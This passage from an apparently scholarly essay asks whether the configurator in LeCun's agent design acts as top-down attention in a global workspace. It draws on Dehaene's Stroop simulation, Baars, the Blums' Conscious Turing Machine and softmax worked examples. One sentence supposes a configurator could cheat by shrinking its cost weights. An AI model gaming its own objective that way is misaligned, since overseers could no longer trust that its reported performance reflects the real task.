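Here *A* is the input that gives the unit its particular function, such as a signal that the ink is green, and *D* is the descending input from higher levels, including the workspace. The function σ increases with its input and keeps the activity between 0 and 1. *F* acts as a volume control. It equals 1 when *D* is 0, rises towards 2 when *D* is strongly positive, and falls towards 0 when *D* is strongly negative.

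Suppose, for example, that a word unit has an input of 3 and a colour unit has an input of 2. Without descending input, the word unit is more active. If the workspace sets *F* to 1.5 for the colour unit and 0.5 for the word unit, the colour unit's input becomes 3 and the word unit's becomes 1.5, so the colour unit is now more active. Amplification alone can reverse the order only if the stronger input is less than twice the weaker one, because *F* never exceeds 2. Suppression has no such limit, because it can reduce an input almost to nothing.

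*F*(*D*) is a setting, but by changing it, the workspace determines whether information about the colour or the word gets through. In this model, the workspace selects information by configuring the processors, which is what the defender thinks the configurator does.

### Learning an effortful task

Dehaene and colleagues tested the mechanism on the Stroop task. A person sees the name of a colour printed in a different colour, such as "blue" in green ink, and has to name the ink colour. This takes effort because people have much more practice at reading words than at naming colours. In the simulation, four input units represent colour words, four input units represent ink colours, and four others represent the spoken names. Each input unit connects directly to the matching name, and the connections from the words are stronger.

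The network can name a colour shown alone, or read a word printed in conflicting ink, using only its processors. After trial 20, the simulation starts rewarding the network, without warning, for naming the ink colour instead of reading the word. The network keeps reading the words and makes a series of errors.

Each error raises a vigilance signal that boosts activity in the workspace. An error moves vigilance, *V*, halfway to its maximum of 1, giving 0.5 + 0.5*V*, while a correct response reduces it by a tenth, to 0.9*V*. One error would raise vigilance from 0.2 to 0.6, and about ten correct responses would bring it back down. An error also temporarily halves the strength of the connections between active workspace units. This makes the current activity pattern unstable, so another tends to replace it.

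For about 30 trials, the workspace goes through various patterns, partly at random. It then settles on one that amplifies the colour units, suppresses the word units and keeps itself active between trials. In simulations with different initial connections, the network always reached such a pattern, after roughly 5 to 50 trials. Earlier models of the Stroop task relied on units wired in advance to represent the rule, whereas this network needed only patchy connections, which ensured that some part of the workspace was already roughly suitable.

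At first, the network needs the workspace to perform the task correctly. Workspace activity stays high even on the occasional trial where the word and the ink agree. If it lapses, the network makes an error, which brings the activity back. Meanwhile, rewards gradually strengthen the connections from colours to names and weaken those from words to names. The network can then go longer and longer without workspace activity, until the processors perform the task by themselves.

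This progression from effort to routine looks a lot like LeCun's account of skill learning, in which the agent first solves a task by planning and then trains a policy to do it directly. But LeCun's configurator still adjusts the policy when the agent acts without planning, whereas the simulated workspace becomes inactive once a task is routine. A robot switching between two well-practised jobs would therefore need its configurator, but on the 1998 account it might not need much of a workspace.

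The simulation also suggests how a configurator could learn. The simulated workspace finds good settings by trial and error. It can't alter its reward, so it can't cheat the way a configurator could by shrinking the cost's weights. But it had to discover only one new rule for four colours, and a partly random search would probably be far too slow for the large networks LeCun has in mind.

Dehaene and colleagues did not intend the simulation as a complete description of a conscious workspace. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) points out that this leaves open what else a conscious system would need. The simulation is good evidence that a workspace could select its contents by configuring other processes. But it can't establish that a module which configures other processes in this way is selecting the workspace's contents, which is closer to what the defender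 needs to show.

### How much uptake requires of attention

A more recent account sets few requirements for top-down attention. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) use "uptake" for the process that determines which information from the modules enters the workspace. They write that attention, conscious or unconscious, ultimately controls uptake. For example, an unconscious process can let an important sound break through to someone absorbed in a book. A process can therefore control uptake without being part of the workspace. This helps the defender, since the configurator has its own box in LeCun's diagram.

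Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require the modules' representations to compete for entry to the workspace through a bottleneck. Both the activity of the modules (bottom-up attention) and the state of the workspace (top-down attention) must influence which ones enter. Their top-down requirement is narrower than GWT-4, which also allows the states of other modules to count. The configurator could still satisfy it, because it takes input from every module, including whichever ones make up the workspace.

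Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example shows how little the workspace's influence might have to involve. It is a language agent, a program that stores its observations, beliefs, desires and plans as sentences and uses a language model to process them. They start from the agents Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Those agents stored everything in a single memory, so nothing had to compete for entry. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans, and a function that periodically chooses 50 items as candidates for the workspace.

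Ten of the 50 places go to the most salient perceptions. The function fills the other 40 with beliefs, desires and plans, which it ranks by a weighted combination of importance, recency and relevance to the agent's current situation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count the relevance score as top-down attention. That score doesn't affect which perceptions get the ten places, though the perception module separately estimates what will be relevant when it rates their salience.

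If one term in a ranking is enough to count as top-down attention, a configurator that makes perception favour screws over cables should easily qualify. It would arguably do more, because it would change how perception processes the scene, while the ranking only sorts existing sentences. But LeCun's design lacks an explicit competition for the configurator to influence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had to add one to the Smallville agents, and a defender might have to add one to LeCun's design.

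They relax some other conditions too. They reject a fixed limit on the size of the workspace, arguing that a person whose working memory grew to ten thousand items would not stop being conscious. They also think the workspace only needs to broadcast to enough modules, not all of them. Both changes make it easier to treat the estimated state of the world as a workspace.

But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are less sure that top-down attention is necessary. They include it because it helps a system coordinate its modules, keep its view of the world coherent and correct its errors. In a footnote, they say they have weaker intuitions about whether a conscious system would stop being conscious if it lost its top-down attention. If it would stay conscious, identifying the configurator with top-down attention would matter less to whether a machine is conscious than GWT-4 implies.

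### LeCun on C1 and C2

LeCun writes only briefly about consciousness and declines to speculate about whether some version of his architecture could have a similar property. He mentions C1 and C2, the labels that Dehaene, Lau and Kouider use for global availability and self-monitoring. He describes C1 as "largely related with the modulation of attention" and says C2 requires a self-monitoring ability, "perhaps assimilable to what the configurator module needs to ...".

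The defender can make something of the remark about C1. LeCun connects C1 with the modulation of attention, and elsewhere he writes that the configurator modulates the other modules' attention circuits. Taken together, these statements suggest that the configurator contributes to C1. But LeCun doesn't make this connection, and when he compares the configurator with a kind of consciousness, he chooses C2. (In a separate passage, he offers the "highly-speculative" idea that the illusion of consciousness is a side effect of a configurator-like module in the brain.)

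His description of C1 is also looser than the theory's, since it leaves out global broadcast. Dehaene holds that attention is necessary but not sufficient for conscious access, and cites a 2002 study by Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene which found that top-down attention can change the effects even of stimuli that people don't consciously see. A module could therefore modulate attention throughout perception without bringing anything into the workspace.

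The configurator could resemble C2 and still play a role in selection. Dehaene lists the information a self-monitoring machine would need about itself, including which modules it has, what each can compute, how fast they work and how likely they are to be correct. All of this would help a configurator choose which sub-network to switch on. He also likens this self-monitoring to attention schema theory, which holds that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention to control it. If this theory is right, a module might monitor the system partly to improve its selections.

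Still, configuring does not require much self-monitoring. The workspace that Dehaene and colleagues simulated in 1998 learned to configure its processors using only reward and vigilance signals. They left self-representation, which would let the simulated organism reflect on its own processes, for future work.

### Carrying contents as well as configuring

Opponents can accept that the configurator makes perception depend on the agent's state but still object that it lacks something essential to the workspace. In Dehaene's account of the neural theory, the workspace neurons that ignite determine what the person is conscious of, and the same neurons configure the processors by sending top-down signals back to all of them. Top-down attention belongs to the workspace because the contents already there help determine what enters next.

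LeCun defines the configurator by what it changes in other modules, and he doesn't describe it as holding a representation of the red screw that those modules can read.

The defender might reply that two modules could share the work. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* distinguishes attentional control, which admits information to the workspace, from working memory, which keeps it there and manipulates it. The configurator could control admission, while the world model and short-term memory handled the working-memory functions. The same paper cites evidence that the brain's mechanisms for the two functions largely overlap, but a machine need not copy the brain in this respect. The defender could add that the pattern that solves the Stroop task stays active between trials, when there is no ink to name, and in this way resembles a task set more than workspace content.

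A version of the simulation with a delay makes the opponents' point clearer. When the network has to wait until the colour has disappeared before it responds, even simple colour naming requires the workspace. Dehaene and colleagues attribute this to two-way connections between the workspace and the processors, which keep the activity going after the input stops. Suppose a light flashes briefly above the hole where the robot should put its screw. In LeCun's design, the short-term memory would store the light's position, and the configurator could prime perception for that part of the bench. But the actor would have to get the position from the memory, because LeCun gives the configurator no role in holding it or passing it on.

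## The case that the configurator is an executive and not part of the workspace

Since the 1980s, workspace theorists have described systems that shape what other processes do without being conscious contents themselves, and they place these systems outside the workspace. If the configurator is such a system, it is an executive, and any workspace in LeCun's design must be in another part of it.

### Contexts and the director

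*In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) compares the mind to a theatre. The stage is working memory, and a spotlight of attention shines on part of it. The actors are thoughts, images and sensations that compete for the spotlight. Only what is in the spotlight is fully conscious, and it then goes out to an audience of unconscious processes.

The theatre also has unseen people backstage, including a playwright, scene setters and a director. They stand for what Baars calls contexts, unconscious systems that shape conscious events. For example, people assume without noticing it that light comes from above. This assumption changes how a face lit from below looks to them, so they may fail to recognise it.

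Some contexts concern goals. Baars and Franklin (2003) treat motives and emotions as goal contexts, and executive functions as hierarchies of goal contexts. Baars's 1988 book, *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, uses the tip-of-the-tongue state as an example. Someone who can't recall a word can still reject the wrong words that come to mind. An intention guides the search, although the word isn't conscious.

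The director stands for the executive. Baars suggests that it works unconsciously, and he links it to the frontal cortex because people with damage there have trouble guiding their actions by long-term goals. The director also listens to what goes out from the stage and uses it to improve the next performance. But Baars writes that the theatre itself "is not an executive". He compares executives to governments that try to control the news media. Executives use the workspace for publicity but are separate from it.

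An opponent of the top-down attention view would have to make the comparison below, because Baars was not writing about LeCun's design.

| Baars's theatre | LeCun's configurator | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts shape what appears on stage without appearing there | It primes perception and the world model, and LeCun doesn't include its settings in the estimated state of the world | Close |
| Influences from backstage help to direct the spotlight | It adjusts the other modules' attention circuits | Close |
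| Goal contexts form hierarchies | It sets subgoals and configures the cost for them | Partial, since LeCun leaves open how it would find a sequence of subgoals |
| The director listens to what the stage broadcasts | It takes input from every other module | Partial, since LeCun doesn't say the input comes through a shared store |
| Many contexts work together | It is a single module | Poor |

The difference in inputs helps the opponents. Baars's director learns about the performance from the stage, but a configurator connected directly to every module could do its job in a machine with no stage. The last row matters less, because a single configurator could contain many sub-networks, each acting as one context.

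In one of Baars's examples, people understand "set" differently after "tennis" than after "tools". He cites evidence that several meanings of a word can be unconsciously active for a few tenths of a second before one becomes conscious, and the context helps determine which one. A context can therefore be outside the workspace and still affect which contents get in, so the opponents can't show that the configurator plays no part in selection just by showing that it works outside the workspace.

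### Theories of executive control

Psychologists and neuroscientists have also explained executive control without using a workspace. Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed in 1980 that people carry out routine actions using schemas, learned programs triggered by suitable circumstances. When several schemas are triggered at once, they inhibit each other and the most active one wins. This competition is enough for making tea, but it can fail when a task is new or dangerous, or when a person has to resist a strong habit. In these cases, a supervisory attentional system biases the competition by making some schemas more active and others less so, but the winning schema still controls what the person does.

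Suppose a robot has fitted so many screws that the sight of an empty hole triggers its screw-fitting routine. If it now has to clear the bench, a supervisor would have to suppress that routine and strengthen the one for putting things away. LeCun's configurator could do much the same by adjusting the robot's policies. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) describes the configurator's purpose as switching between tasks, which is a standard function of executive control.

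The configurator does differ from Norman and Shallice's supervisor, which acts when routine is not enough. The configurator adjusts policies for routine tasks too. System M, which monitors signals such as prediction error, seems better suited than the configurator to detecting when a routine has failed. The supervisor also helps people plan, whereas in LeCun's design the actor, world model and cost module do the planning once the configurator has prepared them. The configurator therefore corresponds to only part of the supervisor.

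Earl Miller and Jonathan Cohen's 2001 theory of the prefrontal cortex is a closer match to the configurator. They proposed that this region maintains patterns of activity that represent goals and the means of achieving them. These patterns send bias signals to other parts of the brain, guiding activity toward some pathways and away from others. Miller and Cohen compare the region to a railway switch operator, who determines where trains go but doesn't drive them. LeCun likewise wants the configurator to route signals and switch on sub-networks, and he suggests that its counterpart in the brain may be in the prefrontal cortex.

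Miller and Cohen were explaining cognitive control, not consciousness. Maia and Cleeremans (2005), in *Consciousness*, observe that many models of attention, working memory and control work by biased competition, although their designers weren't directly trying to explain consciousness. Norman and Shallice's theory is a less clear case because, although it is about the control of action, they associated the supervisor with deliberate, willed action, and Dehaene lists the theory among early proposals about the place of consciousness in the mind. The opponents can therefore say that these theories explain control without a global workspace, but not that all the theorists considered control and consciousness unrelated.

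### A workspace with no executive

The computer scientists Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum have designed a workspace that has no executive. Their Conscious Turing Machine is a mathematical model inspired by Baars's theatre, but *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness and Artificial General Intelligence* (Blum and Blum, 2023) describes it as having "no conductor, no stage director". The stage is a buffer that can hold one item, called a chunk, and the audience is 2²⁴ (about 17 million) processors.

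Blum and Blum (2024), in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, define how the processors compete for the stage:

1. At each tick of a clock, every processor submits a chunk. It contains a short message and a value, which is a positive or negative number. The size of the number, ignoring its sign, is the chunk's intensity and represents how important the processor considers the message.
2. The chunks meet in pairs at the bottom of a branching tree. A random draw decides each match, and chunk *A* beats chunk *B* with probability *f*(*A*) / (*f*(*A*) + *f*(*B*)). In the simplest version, *f* is the intensity.
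3. The winner moves up a level to meet the winner of a neighbouring match. It keeps its message and value, but it now carries the combined intensity of both chunks from the match it won.
4. After 24 rounds, one chunk reaches the stage.
5. One tick later, every processor receives it. Blum and Blum define this simultaneous reception as conscious attention.
6. The processors spend some of their free time on the message, more if its intensity is high, and may submit chunks in response.

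A new competition starts at every tick, so many are under way at once.

The rule in step 3 makes each chunk's overall chance of winning proportional to its own *f*. Suppose there are only four chunks: "red screw" with an intensity of 6, "blue screw" with 2, "low battery" with 3 and "humming noise" with 1. If the two screws meet first, red wins with probability 6/8 and carries an intensity of 8 into the final. The winner of the other match carries 4, so red wins the final with probability 8/12. Its overall chance is

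6/8 × 8/12 = 6/12,

which is its share of the total intensity. The 8s cancel, and the same happens at every level of a larger tree, so it makes no difference where a processor sits. If winners kept only their own intensity, red's chance would be about 0.54 with this arrangement and 0.52 if it met "low battery" first.

Blum and Blum use a random draw because a chunk with an intensity of 1,025 would otherwise always beat one with 1,024. With the draw, each reaches the stage about half the time if all other chunks have negligible intensity.

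Blum and Blum also let the machine have a disposition, *d*, between −1 and 1, and *f* is then the intensity plus *d* times the value. If *d* is 0.5, a chunk with a value of +4 has an *f* of 6 and a chunk with a value of −4 has an *f* of 2, so the positive chunk is three times as likely to reach the stage as the negative one. The disposition affects which contents reach the stage without being one of them. But Blum and Blum treat it as a fixed constant, so the machine has no module that adjusts it.

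### Finding help and keeping to a goal

Without an executive, the machine needs another way to find the right processor for a problem. Blum and Blum give the example of someone at a party who can't remember an acquaintance's name. One processor gets "What's her name?" onto the stage. Another supplies the information that the two met in a neuroscience class, which prompts a third to add that she is interested in consciousness. Another wrongly submits that her name begins with S. Eventually a processor submits "Tina" with high confidence, and the name reaches the stage. A learning algorithm in each processor then adjusts how highly it rates its own information, so the processor that submitted S will have less confidence next time.

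A central executive would need to know in advance which processors could help. Blum and Blum object that Baars doesn't explain how it could know this, and they predict that neither consciousness nor general intelligence requires a central executive.

Neither paper cites LeCun, and the Blums' objection applies only partly to his configurator. An executive could hardly keep track of the knowledge in 17 million processors, but the configurator manages only a handful of modules. It would still have to learn which settings suit each task, and LeCun has no method for training it to do that.

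The Blums also exaggerate how unusual their machine is when they write that all other workspace models have a central executive. The 1998 workspace simulation, for example, had no separate executive module and found its settings by trial and error.

Without an executive, it is harder to keep to a goal. If all the chunks have the same intensity, they reach the stage at random, and Blum and Blum acknowledge that the machine then loses anything like sustained attention. A processor can keep a goal on the stage only by winning the competition repeatedly. Suppose it holds a share *p* of the total intensity and the draws are independent. The chance that its goal is broadcast at least once in ten ticks is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. For this to reach 90%, *p* has to be about 0.21, so reminders of the goal would take up about a fifth of the machine's time on stage.

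The processors do store every broadcast, so a goal may need to be broadcast less often than this. It could be on the stage for one tick and then influence the processors for much longer. In Baars's terms, it would start as a conscious content and become a context. He describes something similar in people, for whom a conscious event can set the context for later ones.

### A working version

*CTM-AI* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which the Blums co-wrote, presents a practical system built on this design. Its processors are AI models that specialise in text, sound, video or the use of particular tools, and usually fewer than ten are active. Each one reports its findings, suggests questions for the others, and scores its own report for relevance, confidence and surprise, with surprise weighted much lower.

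With so few processors, Yu and colleagues replaced the tree with a single random draw that favours higher scores. If the winning report scores above a threshold, it becomes the system's answer. Otherwise the system broadcasts the report to all the processors and they try again. Processors can also form direct links and query each other without using the stage.

Yu and colleagues compared CTM-AI with several other ways of organising the same underlying model, including a centralised one called Orchestra. The table gives F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 100) for the first two tasks and success rates in per cent for the other two.

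| Task | Single model | Orchestra | CTM-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting sarcasm | 71.7 | 55.6 | 72.2 |
| Detecting humour | 70.8 | 54.6 | 72.1 |
| Using software tools | 32.9 | 56.5 | 62.9 |
| Completing tasks on websites | 12.1 | 16.4 | 25.1 |

These results show that competition and broadcast can coordinate a working system without a central executive, but they are weaker evidence that executives are a bad idea. Orchestra did worse than a single model at detecting sarcasm and humour, which may mean it was a poor design for those tasks. On tool use, it did much better than a single model and also beat a multi-agent debate system, which scored 38.0.

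The competition seemed to matter. When Yu and colleagues disabled it, the F1 score for sarcasm fell by 5.6 points, and disabling the broadcast lowered it by 3.5 points.

CTM-AI also seems to have state-dependent selection, the first half of GWT-4. Each processor's report and score depend on its memory, which includes earlier broadcasts. The winner of one round can therefore affect which processor wins the next, even if the video and sound haven't changed. This weakens one reason for identifying the configurator with top-down attention, since a system's selections can depend on its state without a configurator.

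But CTM-AI still has some outside control. The user supplies the task, every processor receives it, and the researchers choose the threshold and the maximum number of rounds. The tests never required the system to decide for itself to switch tasks, which is where an executive would be most useful.

### Whether an executive is evidence of a workspace

The opponents argue that if a workspace can do without an executive, then finding an executive in LeCun's design is no evidence that the design has a workspace. This doesn't follow. A car can run without a radio, but finding a car radio is still some reason to think there is a car nearby. The opponents also need to show that executives are about as common in systems without workspaces as in systems with them.

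Bayes's rule makes the condition exact. If *E* means that a system has an executive and *W* means that it has a workspace, then finding an executive multiplies the odds of a workspace by

P(*E* | *W*) / P(*E* | not *W*).

If 60% of designs with workspaces have executives, and so do 60% of designs without workspaces, then finding an executive in a design doesn't change the odds that it has a workspace. If the second figure were 20%, finding an executive would triple those odds.

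AI systems with an executive but no workspace are easy to find, though nobody seems to have counted them. Yu and colleagues note that most recent systems of cooperating agents have a central executive and give each agent a fixed role. In MetaGPT, one of their examples, a manager directs the flow of information, and that arrangement doesn't require the agents' reports to compete for a shared store. The ratio for AI systems is therefore probably not far above 1, and could be below 1. It may be higher for animals, because evolution could have produced executives and workspaces together.

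The opponents are right on this point, at least about machines. The configurator's presence is weak evidence about whether LeCun's agent has a workspace. The bottleneck of GWT-2 and the broadcast of GWT-3 would be better evidence.

### One system that holds goals and sends bias

The opponents assume that holding contents and biasing other processes are separate jobs. Maia and Cleeremans give a reason to doubt this about the brain. They argue that attention, working memory, cognitive control and consciousness all depend on a single competition between representations across the brain, and that the prefrontal cortex biases this competition. In their view, a stimulus becomes conscious when its representation joins the winning coalition of neurons. The bias affects which coalition wins but doesn't fully determine it, since a striking stimulus can become conscious even when a person is attending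 to something else.

Cohen, Braver and O'Reilly modelled a simple memory task. People watch a series of letters and press the left button when they see an X that follows an A, and the right button for every other letter. When the model receives an A, a prefrontal unit labelled "Left to X" becomes active and stays active after the letter has gone. If an X comes next, it partly activates both responses, and the signal from the prefrontal unit makes the model choose left.

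The unit's activity is both the model's memory that it has just seen an A, which sounds like content, and the bias that makes the model respond to X in a particular way, which sounds like a setting. The difference between content and setting may therefore lie only in how people describe the activity. If the prefrontal cortex works like this, the same neurons could sometimes be both Baars's director and the actor on his stage.

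Opponents can point to another model in the same review, Dehaene and colleagues' simulation of the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two images shown in quick succession. In the simulation, activity from the first image lingers and keeps the second from being processed properly. Maia and Cleeremans note that this workspace model lacks the sustained prefrontal bias of the other models, so competition for a workspace can explain at least one effect without an executive. But Dehaene and colleagues accepted that they would have to add top-down attention to explain a wider range of results.

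Evidence about brains can't settle how an engineer would build a configurator. Some designs would keep executive control separate from the sharing of information between modules. If the configurator raises the weight on a task cost from 0.5 to 2, the robot will try harder to fit the screw, but other modules can't infer from the new weight that the robot is looking for a red one. If the configurator instead adds a token, the token could carry the information "red screw" to the modules that receive it.

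Experiments on a trained robot could test whether holding the goal and biasing perception depend on different mechanisms. Engineers could first find where the configurator represents its goal, then block the other modules from reading that representation while holding the settings fixed. If the robot still found the red screw but could no longer report what it was looking for, or use the goal in a new task, the two jobs would depend on different mechanisms. Engineers could then do the reverse, leaving the goal readable but returning perception to its default settings. If the robot could name the red screw but was no better at finding it than an unprimed robot, that would complete the case. If every way of disrupting one job also disrupted the other, the opponents' distinction would be only one of description.

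Engineers could also replace "red" with "blue" in the configurator's representation, as Anthropic's researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside Claude. That swap changed the language Claude reported but not the language it wrote in. If a robot started searching for blue screws but still reported that it wanted a red one, the result would be the reverse, with the change affecting its behavior but not its report.

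A third test would use the limited capacity that workspace theory requires. Engineers could give the robot increasingly complicated goals and measure how many details of the bench its other modules could still use. If goals and details share one store, a more complicated goal should leave less room for details, even when every detail is relevant to the goal. If the modules could still use just as many details, that would be evidence that the configurator keeps its goals somewhere else.

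## Whether changing settings can amount to selecting contents

The configurator acts on other modules by changing their settings, including cost weights, perceptual filters, routes between sub-networks and extra tokens. It can be the workspace's top-down attention only if changing a setting can put particular content, such as "the red screw on the left", into the shared store.

### The objection

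Let *x* be the robot's camera image, *θ* the settings the configurator chooses, and *z* = *f*(*x*, *θ*) the representation that enters the store. Suppose the configurator primes perception for red screws. With the same settings, the store receives "red screw on the left" if the screw is on the left of the bench and "red screw on the right" if it is on the right. An opponent can therefore argue that the configurator determined how the robot processes a bench, but the content came from the bench itself.

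The opponent has to accept that settings affect the content. If the image stays the same and the priming changes from screws to hazards, a frayed cable can replace the screw in the store. Settings don't determine the content by themselves, but this is a weak objection. If the robot's state alone determined what entered the store, the robot would be hallucinating. Butlin and colleagues require the selection mechanism to respond to the system's state "as well as to new inputs".

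The objection is stronger when it concerns the mechanism, because a setting can change *z* without selecting anything. If the configurator halves the resolution of the whole image, every content becomes blurrier but none drops out. If it doubles the response to red, the blue screw may still get through. The objection is therefore that a module that only issues settings determines how the system processes its inputs, and some other process has to admit one representation and leave out another. The defender has to say what that process is and how the configurator contributes to it.

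### Bias and competition

Desimone and Duncan (1995) suggest an answer in *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention*. In their model, objects compete for processing, and the brain biases the competition towards whatever is relevant at the time. They describe attention as the outcome of many such competitions, and reject the common picture of it as a spotlight that improves the processing of whatever it lands on.

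They trace the competition partly to how visual neurons pool information. A neuron early in the visual system typically responds to a patch of the visual field about 0.2 degrees across, while one in the last area of the pathway for recognising objects responds to a patch about 25 degrees across. A colour-sensitive neuron that pools such a wide area might respond equally to one red object, two yellow ones or three green ones. The more objects in its patch, the less information its response carries about any of them.

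Some of the bias comes from the stimulus, since people easily notice things that are bright, sudden or unlike their surroundings. The rest comes from what Desimone and Duncan call an attentional template, a short-term description of the information a person needs. The template can specify any property, such as shape, colour or location, and inputs that match it have an advantage in the competition.

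In a typical experiment, people are told to report only the black letters, then briefly shown a display of black and white ones. Each extra black letter makes the others harder to report, but extra white letters make almost no difference. The instruction specifies only a colour, but participants report particular letters, such as N, that they were not told to look for.

The defender can say that the configurator's settings work like this template. The configurator doesn't have to specify the content, because a general bias and a competition are enough for one particular content to win. If setting a criterion in advance doesn't count as top-down selection in a robot, it is hard to see why it should count in these participants.

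This is a good reply, but it requires a competition. Desimone and Duncan's template biases a competition that the brain already has, whereas LeCun does not describe one in perception. Desimone and Duncan also think objects compete at several levels between the eyes and the muscles. An object could win at an early level and still not enter the workspace, so the defender needs a competition for entry to the workspace itself.

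### A worked example

Suppose two items, a shiny blue screw (A) and a dull red one (B), compete for a place in the store with scores of 2 and 1. Softmax, the formula a transformer block uses to weight its tokens, gives A a weight of 0.73 and B a weight of 0.27, so A wins because its input is stronger. If the configurator then adds 2 to the score of anything red, B's score rises to 3 and the weights reverse. Any bonus above 1 would have put B ahead, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores.

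Next, suppose there are two red screws, with scores of 2.0 and 2.1 before the bonus. The bonus raises these to 4.0 and 4.1. If only these two screws compete, their weights are 0.48 and 0.52, the same as without the bonus, and a bonus of 20 would not change them. If the blue screw also competes, with its score still at 2, it gets only about 6% of the weight. The configurator has set a criterion that almost excludes the blue screw, but the strength of the input determines which red screw gets more weight.

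Desimone and Duncan explain difficult visual searches in much the same way. When the other objects resemble the target, the template biases attention toward them too, so the target gains less advantage. Each additional object typically adds about 50 milliseconds to the search, although this varies widely between tasks.

A more specific criterion could separate the red screws. Suppose the one with a score of 2.0 is on the left. If the configurator adds another 2 for anything on the left, that screw's weight rises from 0.48 to 0.87. But the configurator can do this only if it has information that the target is on the left. The more precisely its settings single out one object, the more information about that object it needs. A configurator that could reliably pick any one screw out of fifty would have something close to a representation of that screw, which weakens the opponents' sharp division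 between issuing settings and holding contents.

Softmax passes on a weighted average of the items, even when one has a much larger weight than the rest. Suppose the screws with weights of 0.48 and 0.52 are 10 and 30 centimetres from the edge of the bench. If the store received only their averaged position, it would record a screw at about 20 centimetres, where there isn't one. A real network uses vectors with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the average might preserve both positions. The store would then receive both, and the network still wouldn't have selected one screw.

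A limit on capacity therefore has to come from somewhere else. An engineer could make the store accept only the item with the highest score, or multiply every score by a large number before applying softmax. Multiplying by 30 turns the gap of 0.1 between the red screws into a gap of 3, and the weights become 0.05 and 0.95. This change of gain favours neither colour nor location, but it makes the competition much more decisive. Feedback could have a similar effect. If each pass through a loop doubled the gap between the scores, five passes would take it from 0.1 to 3.2, and the leader would have 96% of the weight.

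Butlin and colleagues describe this difference between weighting and choosing as one of the main contrasts between attention in machine learning and attention in brains. Both can involve multiplication, since attention in brains often scales the activity of neurons. But neuroscientists generally think that this scaling comes from top-down feedback, while a transformer compares all its current inputs with one another in parallel. A transformer's attention also has no sudden step like ignition. Butlin and colleagues add that brains have several kinds of attention, possibly with different mechanisms, so it is hard to say which artificial version is most like the biological one.

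### Four ways of adjusting a module

The configurator's methods differ a good deal in how close they come to selection.

Of the configurator's settings, cost weights are the furthest from selecting contents. When the configurator raises the weight on an unfitted screw, the robot may choose a different plan, but perception still produces the same description of the bench. The weights affect content indirectly, because a planner developing a different plan makes the world model predict different futures. If those predictions are in the workspace, the weights have helped change its contents. The robot may also turn its camera towards something new as a result. In both cases, the weights select among actions, and the contents change as a consequence. Similarly, a person's decision to leave a room leads them to see the corridor, but the decision is not attention to the corridor.

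Adjusting the low-level weights in perception is a clear case of bias. It corresponds to the bonus for red in the worked example, and it can help a red screw win a later competition. Strengthening the filters for red strengthens them across the whole image, so the configurator could favour red screws over blue ones this way, but not the red screw on the left over the one on the right. Without a later competition, every screw would still get through, some more strongly than others.

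Routing gates can exclude things completely, unlike softmax, which gives every item with a finite score at least a little weight. What a gate selects depends on what travels along the route. If one route carries everything from the camera and another carries everything from the microphone, closing the microphone's route selects a source, and the store receives whatever the camera supplies. If perception instead gives each object its own route, opening the route for the red screw and closing the others selects a content. The configurator would need to know which route the red screw was on, so it would again need information about particular objects. In LeCun's own example, short-term video prediction, the gates change a prediction without choosing between objects.

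Extra tokens are the best candidate for a setting that selects contents. In cross-attention, a form of machine-learning attention, the network compares a query from one set of representations with the members of another set to determine their weights. A token from the configurator could supply the query "red, threaded, on the left", and perception would give the most weight to the objects that match. Such a query is close to Desimone and Duncan's template, and it can combine several properties without changing the network's own weights. Shen and colleagues' ConfigWM succeeded at ignoring distractors, which is some evidence that this approach works, although ConfigWM's store had no limit that forced the objects to compete.

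A configurator can take part in selecting contents if its settings favour some candidates over others in a competition for a limited store. The configurator would supply the top-down part of the selection, and the competition and the strength of the inputs would supply the rest. LeCun's description allows this arrangement but doesn't require it. An engineer could follow the description and build a configurator that changes only cost weights and filters, in a system where nothing competes for a limited store.

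### Two designs with explicit selection

*Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent* (Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent intended to meet all four workspace conditions. The agent moves through realistic simulations of scanned buildings, looking for one of 21 kinds of object that make a sound, such as a dripping sink or a crackling fireplace. The sound can stop before the agent arrives, so it may have to remember what it heard and combine that with what it sees.

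Separate networks process images and sound. At each step, an attention mechanism weights the visual features, the sound features and the previous contents of the workspace, which serves as the agent's working memory. The mechanism can also put weight on an empty input, so the agent doesn't have to attend to anything. The queries that determine the weights come partly from the workspace, so the same sights and sounds can receive different weights depending on the agent's state. The workspace then sends its contents back to the image and sound networks.

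A query fits the definition of a setting because it is an extra input that changes how the attention mechanism processes its other inputs. In this agent, settings therefore help determine what enters the workspace, and no separate configurator produces them.

Dossa and colleagues trained the agent to imitate a program that always had the correct route. They compared it with a similar agent that had neither the attention mechanism nor the feedback from the workspace, and tested each agent with working memories of 32 to 512 numbers. The workspace agent succeeded about 80% of the time at every size except 256, where some training runs went badly. The comparison agent was less reliable with a small memory but competitive with a large one.

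The attention weights are more relevant to the configurator than the success rates. With a small workspace, the agents mixed sight and sound and shifted their attention as they moved. With a large one, their attention was closer to all-or-nothing and mostly stayed fixed after the start of an episode. A system can therefore have a mechanism for state-dependent selection and hardly use it. If LeCun's agent can hold plenty of information in its estimated state of the world, training may do little to make its configurator selective.

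These results are limited evidence of selection. The agent weights whole senses, so its attention can favour sight over sound but can't by itself favour the sink over the chair. The sights and sounds also changed as the agent moved, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift in attention was due to the state of the workspace. The workspace also retained contents poorly. Dossa and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the target object from the agent's working memory, and its accuracy dropped abruptly once the sound stopped.

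*DeepThought* (Oliveira, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more direct kind of selection. In its design, a supervisor receives inputs from models for language, vision, hearing and the world. The supervisor can focus on particular inputs or outputs of these models, and the system broadcasts the selected tokens to all the modules. Another module learns which actions improve the world model's predictions and suggests them to the supervisor, which may or may not attend to them.

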